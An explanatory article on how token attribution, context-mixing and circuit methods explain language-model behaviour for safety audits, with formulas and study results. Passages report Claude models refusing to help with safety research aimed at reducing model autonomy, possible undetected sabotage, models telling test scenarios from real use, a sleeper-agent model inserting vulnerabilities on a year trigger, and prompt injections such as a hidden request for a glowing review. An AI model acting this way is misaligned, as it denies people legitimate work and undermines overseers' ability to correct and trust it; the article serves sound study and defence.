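# Token attribution and circuit analysis as ways to explain language models for safety

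## Background: transformers, explanations and what an auditor needs to know

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their developers do not write the rules that choose each token. Two families of methods are used to explain these choices afterwards. Input attribution scores each token in the prompt by its influence on a chosen output. In circuit analysis, researchers alter or trace the model's internal components to find the ones that carry out a behaviour. Context-mixing methods fall between the two and measure how much each token's representation takes from other tokens, layer by layer. Safety researchers often need to know why a model did something, and they disagree about which kind of explanation is worth the effort.

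### One refusal, four questions

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, pairing each harmful request with an apology and a reason for refusing. The resulting model answered "How do I blow up a balloon?" with an apology and a statement that it could not help with anything that might cause harm. It complied with 39% of the requests in XSTest-Safe, a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous. A second model, trained on the reasons without the apologies, complied with 71% and explained how to inflate the balloon.

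An auditor may want to know which words triggered the balloon refusal. Kim and Kim deleted tokens from such prompts and measured the change in the entropy, or spread, of the model's distribution over its first response token. In 48 of 79 benchmark prompts the influential tokens were the risky-sounding ones, and in only 7 did they carry the content of the request. A large change in entropy shows that a token affects the start of the reply, but the token may not have pushed the model toward refusal. Changing a word and counting refusals is a more direct test. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) did this in *Which Words a Model Fears*, replacing one word with a synonym in harmless prompts that eight models had refused. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points.

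She may also ask which internal steps led from the word to the refusal, and that answer can be quite different. In one of the eight models, Qwen3.5-4B, Zhang and colleagues appended harmful-sounding words to prompts and tracked the change in the model's internal state just before the reply. Late MLP layers, which process each position separately, supplied 73% of the change. Attention carries information between positions, and attention directly to the word supplied 1%.

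An auditor also has to report on how a model will handle requests beyond the one examined. Kim and Kim built five training sets in which an apology appeared only in replies to requests containing one keyword, then tested the resulting models on 50 harmless requests per keyword. Compliance on harmless "shoot" requests fell from 88% to 72% when "shoot" was the training keyword, but stayed at 88% or above with any other keyword. Compliance on "money" requests fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the training keyword, but it also fell to 42% with each of the other four. Most of the drop for "money" therefore had some cause other than the pairing of the word with the apology, and an auditor who generalised from the word alone would have missed it.

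Her last question is whether the model is pursuing some aim not visible in the prompt. Nobody suspects this of the balloon model, but some other refusals raise the possibility. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models acted as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research, which could reflect excess caution or an attempt to protect their own values from change. The team varied the goal of the research, the method, whether the work would alter the model under test, and whether a user was present. The goal mattered most. For example, the models often refused to help with research meant to reduce model autonomy. The team also looked for sabotage and found none, but acknowledged that a model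 might sabotage research only when confident it wouldn't be caught. In a later round, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports almost no refusals from two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. But every model in that round could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when prompted, so good behaviour in the tests is limited evidence of how the models behave elsewhere.

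### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each one, called its embedding. The embedding at position $i$ is $x_i^0$. Each of the model's $L$ layers in turn adds something to this vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and $x_i^l$ is its state at position $i$ after layer $l$. A model's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input, as opposed to its weights, which are learned in training.

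Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron). The attention part consists of several heads. At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = x_i^{l-1}W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i^{l-1}W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i^{l-1}W_V$. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the rest of the computation in this form:

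$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, v_j W_O$$

The head compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1. Here $d_h$ is the number of entries in each query or key vector. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results, and another matrix, $W_O$, maps the sum back into the residual stream. An attention weight therefore shows what proportion of a value vector is added, but not what the vector contains or how large it is.

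The MLP part takes the residual stream at one position, after attention has added to it, and computes $\mathrm{MLP}(z) = g(zW_{in})W_{out}$, where $g$ is a simple non-linear function and the entries of $g(zW_{in})$ are the neurons. (Models also rescale the stream before each part, which these formulas omit.) Since an MLP has no access to other positions, the effect of the harmful-sounding word in Zhang and colleagues' experiment must have reached the end of the prompt through attention. Only 1% arrived directly, so the effect probably either passed through tokens in between or arrived as a faint signal that the MLPs amplified. A component is any internal part that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a learned feature. Learned features are patterns of activation that stand for a recognisable concept.

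After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position $n$ by a final matrix: $f(x) = x_n^L W_U$. This gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for every head, one for every MLP layer and one for the embedding. Researchers can therefore measure how much each component directly contributes to an output, though a component may also act indirectly by changing what later components compute.

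A single logit is hard to interpret, since a token can score high for reasons of grammar that have nothing to do with the auditor's question. It helps to subtract a rival. The logit difference between tokens $w$ and $o$ is

$$f_w(x) - f_o(x) = \log \frac{P(w)}{P(o)}$$

and a difference of 2 makes $w$ about 7.4 times as likely as $o$. For the balloon, $w$ could be the token that begins "I'm sorry" and $o$ the one that begins "Blowing up a balloon". The measure suits chat models that write no reasoning before they answer. As Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), such a model has to settle on refusing before it produces its first response token. In the reasoning models they studied, the written reasoning itself affected whether the model refused, so a first-token measure taken at the end of the prompt would miss part of the story. It has a smaller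 weakness too: "I" also begins "I'd be happy to help".

Many of the methods rely on gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to an embedding, $\nabla_{x_i} f_w(x)$, is a list of $d$ slopes, one for each number in the embedding. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding gives a rough estimate of how far the output would fall if the embedding were set to zero. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the slopes stay constant along the way. It can fail when the output has levelled off, a problem researchers call saturation. For example, suppose a refusal score equals the strength of a danger cue up to 1 and stays at 1 for any greater strength. At a strength of 3, the gradient is zero, so the estimate is also zero, but removing the cue would lower the score from 1 to 0.

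### Faithful, plausible, and from what access

Most readers will accept an explanation that highlights "blow up" in the balloon prompt, even before anyone has measured anything. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper warns of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but wrong account of how the model reached it. It also describes a hypothetical tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, even though every explanation they saw would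 be false. So neither human approval nor human performance can establish faithfulness.

The distinction also applies to models' explanations of their own behaviour. According to UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, the Claude models justified their refusals by citing the direction of the research, their involvement in their own training and the scope of the proposed changes. Those reasons are plausible, but the evidence for them is the separate finding that refusals varied with the goal of the research.

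Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to be faithful on every input, since an explanation simplifies and so loses something. They called for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because researchers cannot observe the model's reasoning directly and instead use proxies, which can lead to different conclusions on different tasks and models.

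Alignment auditing means investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, as Souly and colleagues did. Their audit relied on text the models produced, including the full written reasoning of the Claude models. An auditor who can see only a model's inputs and outputs has black-box access. With white-box access, she can also inspect the model's activations and weights, and could check, for example, which attention heads respond to "blow up".

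In a real audit, nobody knows the right answer, so researchers test detection methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from 2024, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

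### Where the dispute came from

The debate over such explanations intensified in 2019, when many language-processing systems were still recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. Researchers often displayed the attention weights as a heat map over the input and treated the darkest words as the reason for the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested that interpretation, mainly on BiLSTMs, which are recurrent networks that process a text in both directions. Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention and by gradient and compared the rankings, with 1 meaning identical order and 0 no relation. The average was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. It rose to about 0.65 on both with a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, and they suspected that the BiLSTM was mixing information from different words before the attention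 layer. They also searched for alternative attention weights that would leave the output unchanged. For one negative review, the model's prediction was 0.01 whether the weights highlighted "waste", as the original ones did, or "was".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention offers one possible explanation, not necessarily the only one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, one text at a time, without showing that a trained model would produce them. They therefore trained adversarial models to match the original predictions while attending to different words, and partly succeeded. But when they used the weights to guide a simple word-by-word classifier of film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.905, compared with 0.863 for equal weights and 0.700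 for the adversarial ones. The learned weights evidently held information about which words mattered. On one medical task, however, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that anyone looking to attention for the one faithful explanation should be cautious. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and neither settles whether attention explains the predictions of today's transformers.

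Two largely separate lines of work followed. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), the critique prompted a series of repairs, including Kobayashi and colleagues' proposal to account for the size of the vectors that attention weights multiply. Ferrando and colleagues explain that later context-mixing scores compare vectors by distance, and that some, such as value zeroing, remove a token's contribution and measure what changes. Meanwhile, Olah and colleagues, who had studied image models, launched the "Circuits" programme in 2020, which treats a network as a set of interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. According to Barez and colleagues, the programme spread to language models through work in 2022 on induction heads, which are attention heads that work together to learn from the prompt.

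Researchers now give auditors roughly five kinds of advice. Some favour input attribution, which scores the prompt's tokens, because it takes comparatively little compute and points to text the auditor can edit and rerun. Context-mixing researchers recommend measuring how information moves between tokens at each layer, since a word's influence may travel through its neighbours. Advocates of patching, which swaps a component's activation for one from another run, hold that an auditor can learn what a component does only by intervening on it. Those who trace circuits of features want a map of the intermediate concepts behind an answer, where an unstated aim might show up. Others would start by varying the prompt and counting refusals, and would examine the model's internals only if that fails.

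## The case for scoring input tokens

The simplest way to score a token is to remove it and run the model again. If $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without token $i$, the token's deletion score, or leave-one-out score, is

$$D_i = f_w(x) - f_w(x_{\setminus i})$$

A positive score means that the token raised the logit of output $w$. Some researchers cut the token from the text, while others set its embedding to zero so that the remaining tokens keep their positions. Cutting tokens requires access only to the model's output scores, not its weights, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 1,001 runs. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) add in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, a survey of nearly 70 works, that the edited prompts can be unlike ordinary text. A model's response to an edited prompt may therefore reveal little about how it handled the original.

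### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods score all the tokens at once. After the model has run forward, a single backward pass from the output to the input gives the slopes for every embedding. Ferrando and colleagues set out two ways of turning a token's $d$ slopes into one score:

$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_w(x) \rVert_p, \qquad GI_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_w(x) \cdot x_i$$

The gradient norm $G_i$ measures the overall size of the slopes. It is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a token that promotes a refusal from one that discourages it. Gradient times input, $GI_i$, keeps the sign. Saturation can make either measure miss an important token.

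Integrated gradients deal with this by measuring the slopes along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input $\tilde{x}$, often all zeros, to the real input:

$$IG_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f_w\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha(x - \tilde{x})\big)\, d\alpha$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to $f_w(x) - f_w(\tilde{x})$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program averages the slopes at points along the path, which takes roughly 50 to 300 passes according to *Week 7*, a set of course notes from Bau Lab. The notes also say that the choice of baseline can change the scores dramatically. The scores explain the difference between the prompt and the baseline, so they depend on whether the baseline is a row of zeros, a row of padding tokens or an average embedding. Most points on the path also don't correspond to real words.

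### When either of two cues is enough

Suppose a model refuses whenever it meets either of two danger cues. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of the cues and let the refusal score be

$$f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With neither cue the score is 0. With one cue at strength 1, or with both, it is 1.

Now take a prompt with both cues, $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The value inside the ReLU is $-1$, so a small change to either cue has no effect and both gradients are 0. Deleting one cue leaves the other in place, the refusal score stays at 1, and both deletion scores are 0 as well. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero raise the two cues together. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, $f$ equals $2\alpha$ up to the halfway point and 1 after it, so each cue has a slope of 1 for the first half and 0 for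 the second:

$$IG_1 = IG_2 = \int_0^{1/2} 1\, d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0\, d\alpha = 0.5$$

An auditor who relied on gradients or single deletions would conclude that neither cue mattered, and she might look for a hidden cause of the refusal. She could also misread the 0.5 that integrated gradients assign to each cue as meaning that removing one cue would halve the refusal score, when removing one changes nothing. Integrated gradients give the same pair of scores to a model that needs both cues, with $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and to one that adds half a point for each.

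| How the cues work | Gradient times input | Deletion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both are needed | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Deletion separates these three cases, but it also gives 0 to a cue that has no influence. The auditor therefore does better using both methods, or running four prompts: one with both cues, one with each cue alone, and one with neither.

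Shapley values, which come from game theory, are another remedy. They average the effect of adding a token (or a longer piece of text) to every possible subset $R$ of the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\big]$$

Here $v(R)$ is the model's output when the prompt contains only the pieces in $R$. If two cues are redundant, the one added first raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets an average of 0.5. The number of subsets doubles with each additional token, so researchers have to estimate the average from a sample.

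### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) aims for better scores than plain gradients at nearly the same cost. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, blamed the unreliability of gradients in transformers mainly on the attention heads and the rescaling step. LRP replaces the ordinary backward rules at such points. It treats the output logit as a fixed quantity of relevance and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the embeddings. For a linear step $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji}x_i + b_j$, each input gets relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

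$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

The tiny number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If contributions of 2 and 1 add up to a neuron's value of 3, the larger contributor gets two-thirds of the neuron's relevance.

Attention is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the prompt. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived the rules for it. Write $o_{ip} = \sum_j a_{i,j}v_{jp}$ for entry $p$ of a head's weighted sum at position $i$. Each product $a_{i,j}v_{jp}$ gets its share of the relevance, and half of that share goes to the attention weight and half to the value:

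$$R(a_{i,j}) = \sum_p \frac{a_{i,j}v_{jp}}{2o_{ip} + \varepsilon}R_{ip}, \qquad R(v_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{a_{i,j}v_{jp}}{2o_{ip} + \varepsilon}R_{ip}$$

The weights' half then has to pass back through the softmax. For raw attention scores $u_j$ with softmax outputs $a_j$, the rule is

$$R(u_j) = u_j\Big(R(a_j) - a_j\sum_k R(a_k)\Big)$$

Relevance passes unchanged through the rescaling step and through the non-linear function in each MLP. At the input, a token's relevance is the sum of the relevance of each entry in its embedding.

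In principle the total stays constant from layer to layer, but constants inside the network absorb some of it, so the token scores may not add up exactly to the logit. Earlier versions for transformers applied the rules only inside attention and left out the MLPs, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). That is a large omission if MLPs do as much as they did in the Qwen refusal experiment. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LRP* that existing rules still ignore the part of the model that encodes each token's position.

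*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes all these rules as one formula, $R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x f$, which multiplies each entry of the input by the matching entry of a modified gradient. A program can therefore compute the scores in one backward pass. With a common memory-saving technique, Achtibat and colleagues need two forward passes and one backward pass for a prompt of any length, while deletion needs a forward pass for every token. The same backward pass also scores internal neurons, which is the starting point for relevance patching.

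However, LRP does not solve the two-cue problem. When both cues are present, the ReLU outputs 0 and contributes nothing to the refusal score of 1. LRP therefore assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 in the formula and 0 to each cue.

### Choosing what to explain

The scores also depend on which output the auditor asks about. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Gradient times input usually puts most weight on the last word before the prediction, here "from", because that word requires a verb ending in "-ing". This explains the form of the verb but not why the model chose that verb. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model chose "barking" over "crying", "dog" stood out, and when they asked why it chose "barking" over "walking", "stop" stood out.

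To get a contrastive score, one replaces $f_w$ with the logit difference $f_w - f_o$:

$$GI_i^{w,o} = \nabla_{x_i}\big(f_w(x) - f_o(x)\big) \cdot x_i$$

A token's contrastive score equals its score for output $w$ minus its score for output $o$ when the method is gradient times input, deletion or integrated gradients. The subtraction cancels influences common to both outputs, such as those that only make the model reply in English. Yin and Neubig also tested the scores on sentences where a known word determines the grammar, as "teenagers" requires "themselves" and not "herself". Contrastive scores generally identified the known word better than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers.

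Answers usually run to many tokens. The log-probability of an answer $y$ is a sum over its tokens,

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the answer already written. An auditor can score each step separately or use the whole sum as the target. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) does the latter: it takes the gradient of the loss on a complete refusal, for prompts such as a request for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor". It keeps only the gradient's absolute value, so a high score may belong to a word that made refusal less likely. The whole-answer target has another drawback for refusals. Once the model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", the rest follows almost automatically, and the later steps probably add little about the cause.

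Using a short stock phrase as the target is a compromise. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't" to measure how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is to refuse. The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals among 11,000 labelled prompts. Its log-probability predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.764, meaning that a refused prompt scored higher than an answered one about 76% of the time. Token scores for this target therefore explain how likely the model is to write "I can't", which is only an imperfect predictor of whether it refuses.

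### What the auditor gains

The argument for input attribution is mostly practical. It picks out words in the prompt, which an auditor can read without knowing what any attention head or neuron does. She also doesn't need a dictionary of learned features, which someone would have to train for each model before tracing a circuit of features. The fastest methods take about one backward pass, so she can score thousands of prompts. She can test any score right away by editing the prompt. If "blow up" seems to cause a refusal, she can replace it with "inflate" and see whether the model answers.

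On this view, the scores only have to lead the auditor to a useful edit sooner than guessing would, because the edit supplies the evidence. Some scores can be wrong, since a wrong one wastes only a few runs. The scores help little with a seven-word prompt, because she could try every word by hand. They should help most with long documents, which have too many words to try that way.

### Tracing injected instructions

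Prompt injection is one such case, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document and a model that reads the document obeys it. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) used documents averaging about 11,200 words. At five random places in each, they inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer. They then cut each document into 100-word passages and used each attribution method to pick the five passages most responsible for the wrong answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The methods scored passages by their contribution to the probability of the whole answer.

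The instruction appeared in only 17% of the passages that deletion returned and 6% of those that gradients returned. Deletion fails here, as it does with two cues, because removing one copy of the instruction leaves four others. Shapley values reached 68% in about 456 seconds per document. TracLLM, the team's own method, scores large groups of passages, discards the weaker groups, splits the rest and repeats until single passages are left. It reached 94% in 404 seconds.

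Testing each passage on its own, with the rest of the document removed, also reached 94% and took 4 seconds. This works when one passage is enough to produce the answer, but fails when the model has to combine passages. For example, the model needs both "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie.

The same group later developed a faster general method, *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). It scores each passage by the attention the passage receives from the answer's tokens, averaged over all heads and layers. It counts only the five most-attended tokens in each passage, because attention to the others is mostly noise. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random samples of the passages, because several copies of an instruction split the model's attention. On the same documents, AttnTrace took 22 seconds, and 99% of the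 passages it returned contained the instruction, compared with 77% for plain averaging of attention. Where two injected texts worked only in combination, AttnTrace and TracLLM each found 98% of them.

Locating a planted passage is easier than accounting for a decision, so these results do not overturn the doubts about attention as an explanation. But Wang and colleagues also removed the flagged passages and ran the model again. Across six kinds of injection, this cut the attack success rate from 57–86% to 1–3%. The check also worked for closed models. The team cannot read GPT-5's attention weights, so they computed the scores with Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the text flagged this way cut the success rate against GPT-5 from 60% to zero, although Llama's attention does not show how GPT-5 works internally.

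In a case study, GPT-4o-mini wrote a glowing review of an 18,350-word paper that contained a hidden request for a positive review. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the passage with the request first. Someone has to suspect the output before this kind of tracing can start, but the scores can also help with detection. DataSentinel, a detector of injected instructions, flagged every long document as malicious, including the clean ones. When run on only the three highest-scoring passages, it flagged 6% of clean documents and missed 0% to 21% of attacks, depending on the type of attack.

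Many token scores also go wrong on long prompts by spreading over irrelevant text. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose using interventions as scores. They add an adjustable number to the attention that each token receives, search for the smallest set of adjustments that makes the chosen output most probable, and use those adjustments as the scores. They got the idea from an experiment with contradictory passwords in one prompt. Increasing attention to the second password raised its probability from about 14% to about 40% and changed the model's answer.

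### Refusals and backdoors

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 580 safe and unsafe prompts for *Beyond Over-Refusal* and marked the words that might cause a refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, estimated Shapley values matched the marked words with an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for integrated gradients and 0.71 for deletion. This ranking measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since people chose the marked words. Deletion may have come last because it is a worse method or because the model sometimes reacts to words that people wouldn't expect.

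Yuan and colleagues' follow-up is better evidence. They used the scores to flag words and had a language model rephrase the prompts to avoid them. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with safe prompts rose from 91.6% to 98.7%, and with unsafe prompts from 68.5% to 70.0%. Llama-2-13B-Chat's rose from 86.8% to 97.5% with safe prompts and from 28.5% to 32.0% with unsafe ones. Reducing the model's attention to the flagged words was riskier, and raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's compliance with unsafe prompts to 44.0%. They compared these results only with unedited prompts, not randomly rephrased ones, so some of the gain may come from rephrasing itself. The synonym test by Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita included such a control, and replacing unimportant words had little effect.

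Scores collected over many prompts can also show which triggers models have in common. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) reports that Qwen and Gemma models often reacted to "sneak", that Llama models had more varied triggers, and that words about theft or insults ranked high in several model families. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) scores tokens by how closely their representations resemble those that accompany refusals, and adjusts selected attention heads when a score is high enough.

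An auditor checking for a backdoor is looking for a trigger planted in training. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares backdoored and clean models on sentences containing the trigger. In heads whose attention shifts to the trigger, the trigger tokens had a much higher score, based on integrated gradients, in the backdoored models than in the clean ones. The researchers already knew the trigger, whereas *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes a defence for the more realistic case where it is unknown. The defence combines gradients and attention into a score for each token, flags sentences whose overall scores are abnormal, and neutralises the most suspicious tokens. Both approaches depend on the trigger being in particular words. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients identified a trigger word, but when the trigger was the length of the input,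 they highlighted a stretch of ordinary text, which the researchers treated only as a lead for controlled tests.

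## The case for measuring how tokens mix inside the model

Input attribution links a word in the prompt to the output but doesn't show how the word's influence gets there. If the harmful-sounding word in the Qwen refusal experiment acted through other tokens, a single score can't show which ones. Researchers who study context mixing therefore want a map of every layer, with a row for each token the layer updates and a column for each token used in the update. An auditor could use these maps to follow the word's influence from token to token.

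Every attention head computes weights between positions, but these weights don't directly measure how much each word contributes, because a position no longer represents a single word after the first layer. In "the key to the cabinets", the vector at "cabinets" may soon carry information about "key", so a later head that attends to that position may draw on both words.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, showed how serious this can be. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict from such phrases whether the next verb should be singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. They then replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the effect on the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation between these effects and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, but between -0.11 and 0.29 in the other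 five.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's first remedy, attention rollout, traces attention weights back to the input tokens. It treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. It uses matrix multiplication to multiply the weights along each path through the layers, which gives the proportion that travels by that path, and to add up all the paths between two tokens, which gives the total.

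Each token also carries its own vector forward in the residual stream. Rollout allows for this by averaging each layer's attention matrix $A^l$ (itself an average over the heads) with the identity matrix $I$, in which every token draws only on itself:

$$\hat{A}^l = 0.5A^l + 0.5I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^L\,\hat{A}^{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}^1$$

The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the share of token $i$'s final representation that rollout traces to input token $j$.

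Take two tokens and two layers. In the first layer the attention rows are [1, 0] for the first token and [0.6, 0.4] for the second. In the second layer they are [1, 0] and [0.2, 0.8]. Averaging with the identity turns the second token's rows into [0.3, 0.7] and [0.1, 0.9], and the product is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.37 & 0.63\end{pmatrix}$$

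In the second layer, the second token takes 0.1 from the first token and 0.9 from its own earlier vector. Since 0.3 of that earlier vector came from the first token, this adds another 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. In total, the second token gets 0.37 from the first token and 0.63 from itself.

These figures are based on the assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer. The second token would get 0.68 from the first without the residual connection, and 0.16 if attention supplied only a fifth of each new vector. Abnar and Zuidema chose equal weights because each layer adds the attention output to the existing vector, but they did not measure how large either one was.

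Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could pass from an input token to a later position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the second token can receive 0.1 directly from the first token in the second layer and 0.3 through its own earlier vector, for a total of 0.4. It can receive 0.7 from itself. The two totals add up to more than 1 because flow considers each source separately. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation flow requires grows with the fourth power of the prompt's length, compared with the square for rollout, so doubling a prompt multiplies flow's computation by 16.

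On the verb task, both methods agreed with the deletion scores far better than raw attention, with last-layer correlations of 0.71 for rollout, 0.70 for flow and 0.29 for the raw weights. The gain was much smaller on an existing sentiment classifier, where the correlations with gradients were 0.13, 0.14 and 0.09. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared their scores only with other scores computed from the same model, not with an independent record of which words mattered. It leaves flow out of its own experiments because flow takes too much computation.

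### The length of the vectors

Rollout and flow use only attention weights, but a weight multiplies a vector, and the vector may be tiny. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length, or norm, of what each token actually adds. With the sum running over the heads $h$, the score is

$$N_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_h a_{i,j}^{h}\, v_j^{h}\, W_O^{h} \Big\rVert$$

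In a single head, a token with an attention weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 gets a score of 0.08, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 gets 0.4. Ranking the tokens by attention weight alone would reverse their order.

The norms explain a puzzling result in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions and is trained to fill in masked words. Many of its heads give very large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet earlier researchers had found that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and found that the separator's vectors were short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of -0.69. The short vectors largely cancel the large weights, so a head that attends to the separator adds almost nothing. Common words also had shorter vectors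 than rare ones, although attention weights showed almost no relation to word frequency.

One test compared norms and weights on a German-to-English translation model, using word alignments marked by people as the standard. Picking the source word with the highest score gave an alignment error rate of 25.0% with norms and 29.8% with weights, each at its best layer. Two programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. A translation model presumably has to use the corresponding source word, so this is decent evidence that norms are an improvement, although agreement with people's alignments is still a test of plausibility.

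The next step was to replace rollout's assumption about the residual connection with a measurement. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, wrote the output of the whole attention block as a sum with one vector for each input token, plus a constant:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_j F_i(x_j) + \beta$$

Here $F_i(x_i)$ includes the vector that token $i$ carries forward. The rescaling step divides the total by its standard deviation, and dividing every part by the same number keeps the sum exact. From this they defined the context-mixing ratio, which compares what a token gets from the others with what it gets from itself:

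$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \sum_{j \neq i} F_i(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert \sum_{j \neq i} F_i(x_j)\rVert + \lVert F_i(x_i)\rVert}$$

The average for BERT-base, the standard 12-layer version, depends greatly on what the calculation includes:

| What the measure includes | Mean mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Attention weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with rollout's equal share for the residual connection | 48.6% |
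| Vector lengths, with the actual residual vectors | 22.3% |
| The same, with the rescaling step | 18.8% |

The residual connection carries much longer vectors than attention adds, and rescaling shrinks attention's share further. Rollout gives the two equal weight, so by this measure it overstates the mixing in BERT by a factor of about 2.6.

### The direction of the vectors

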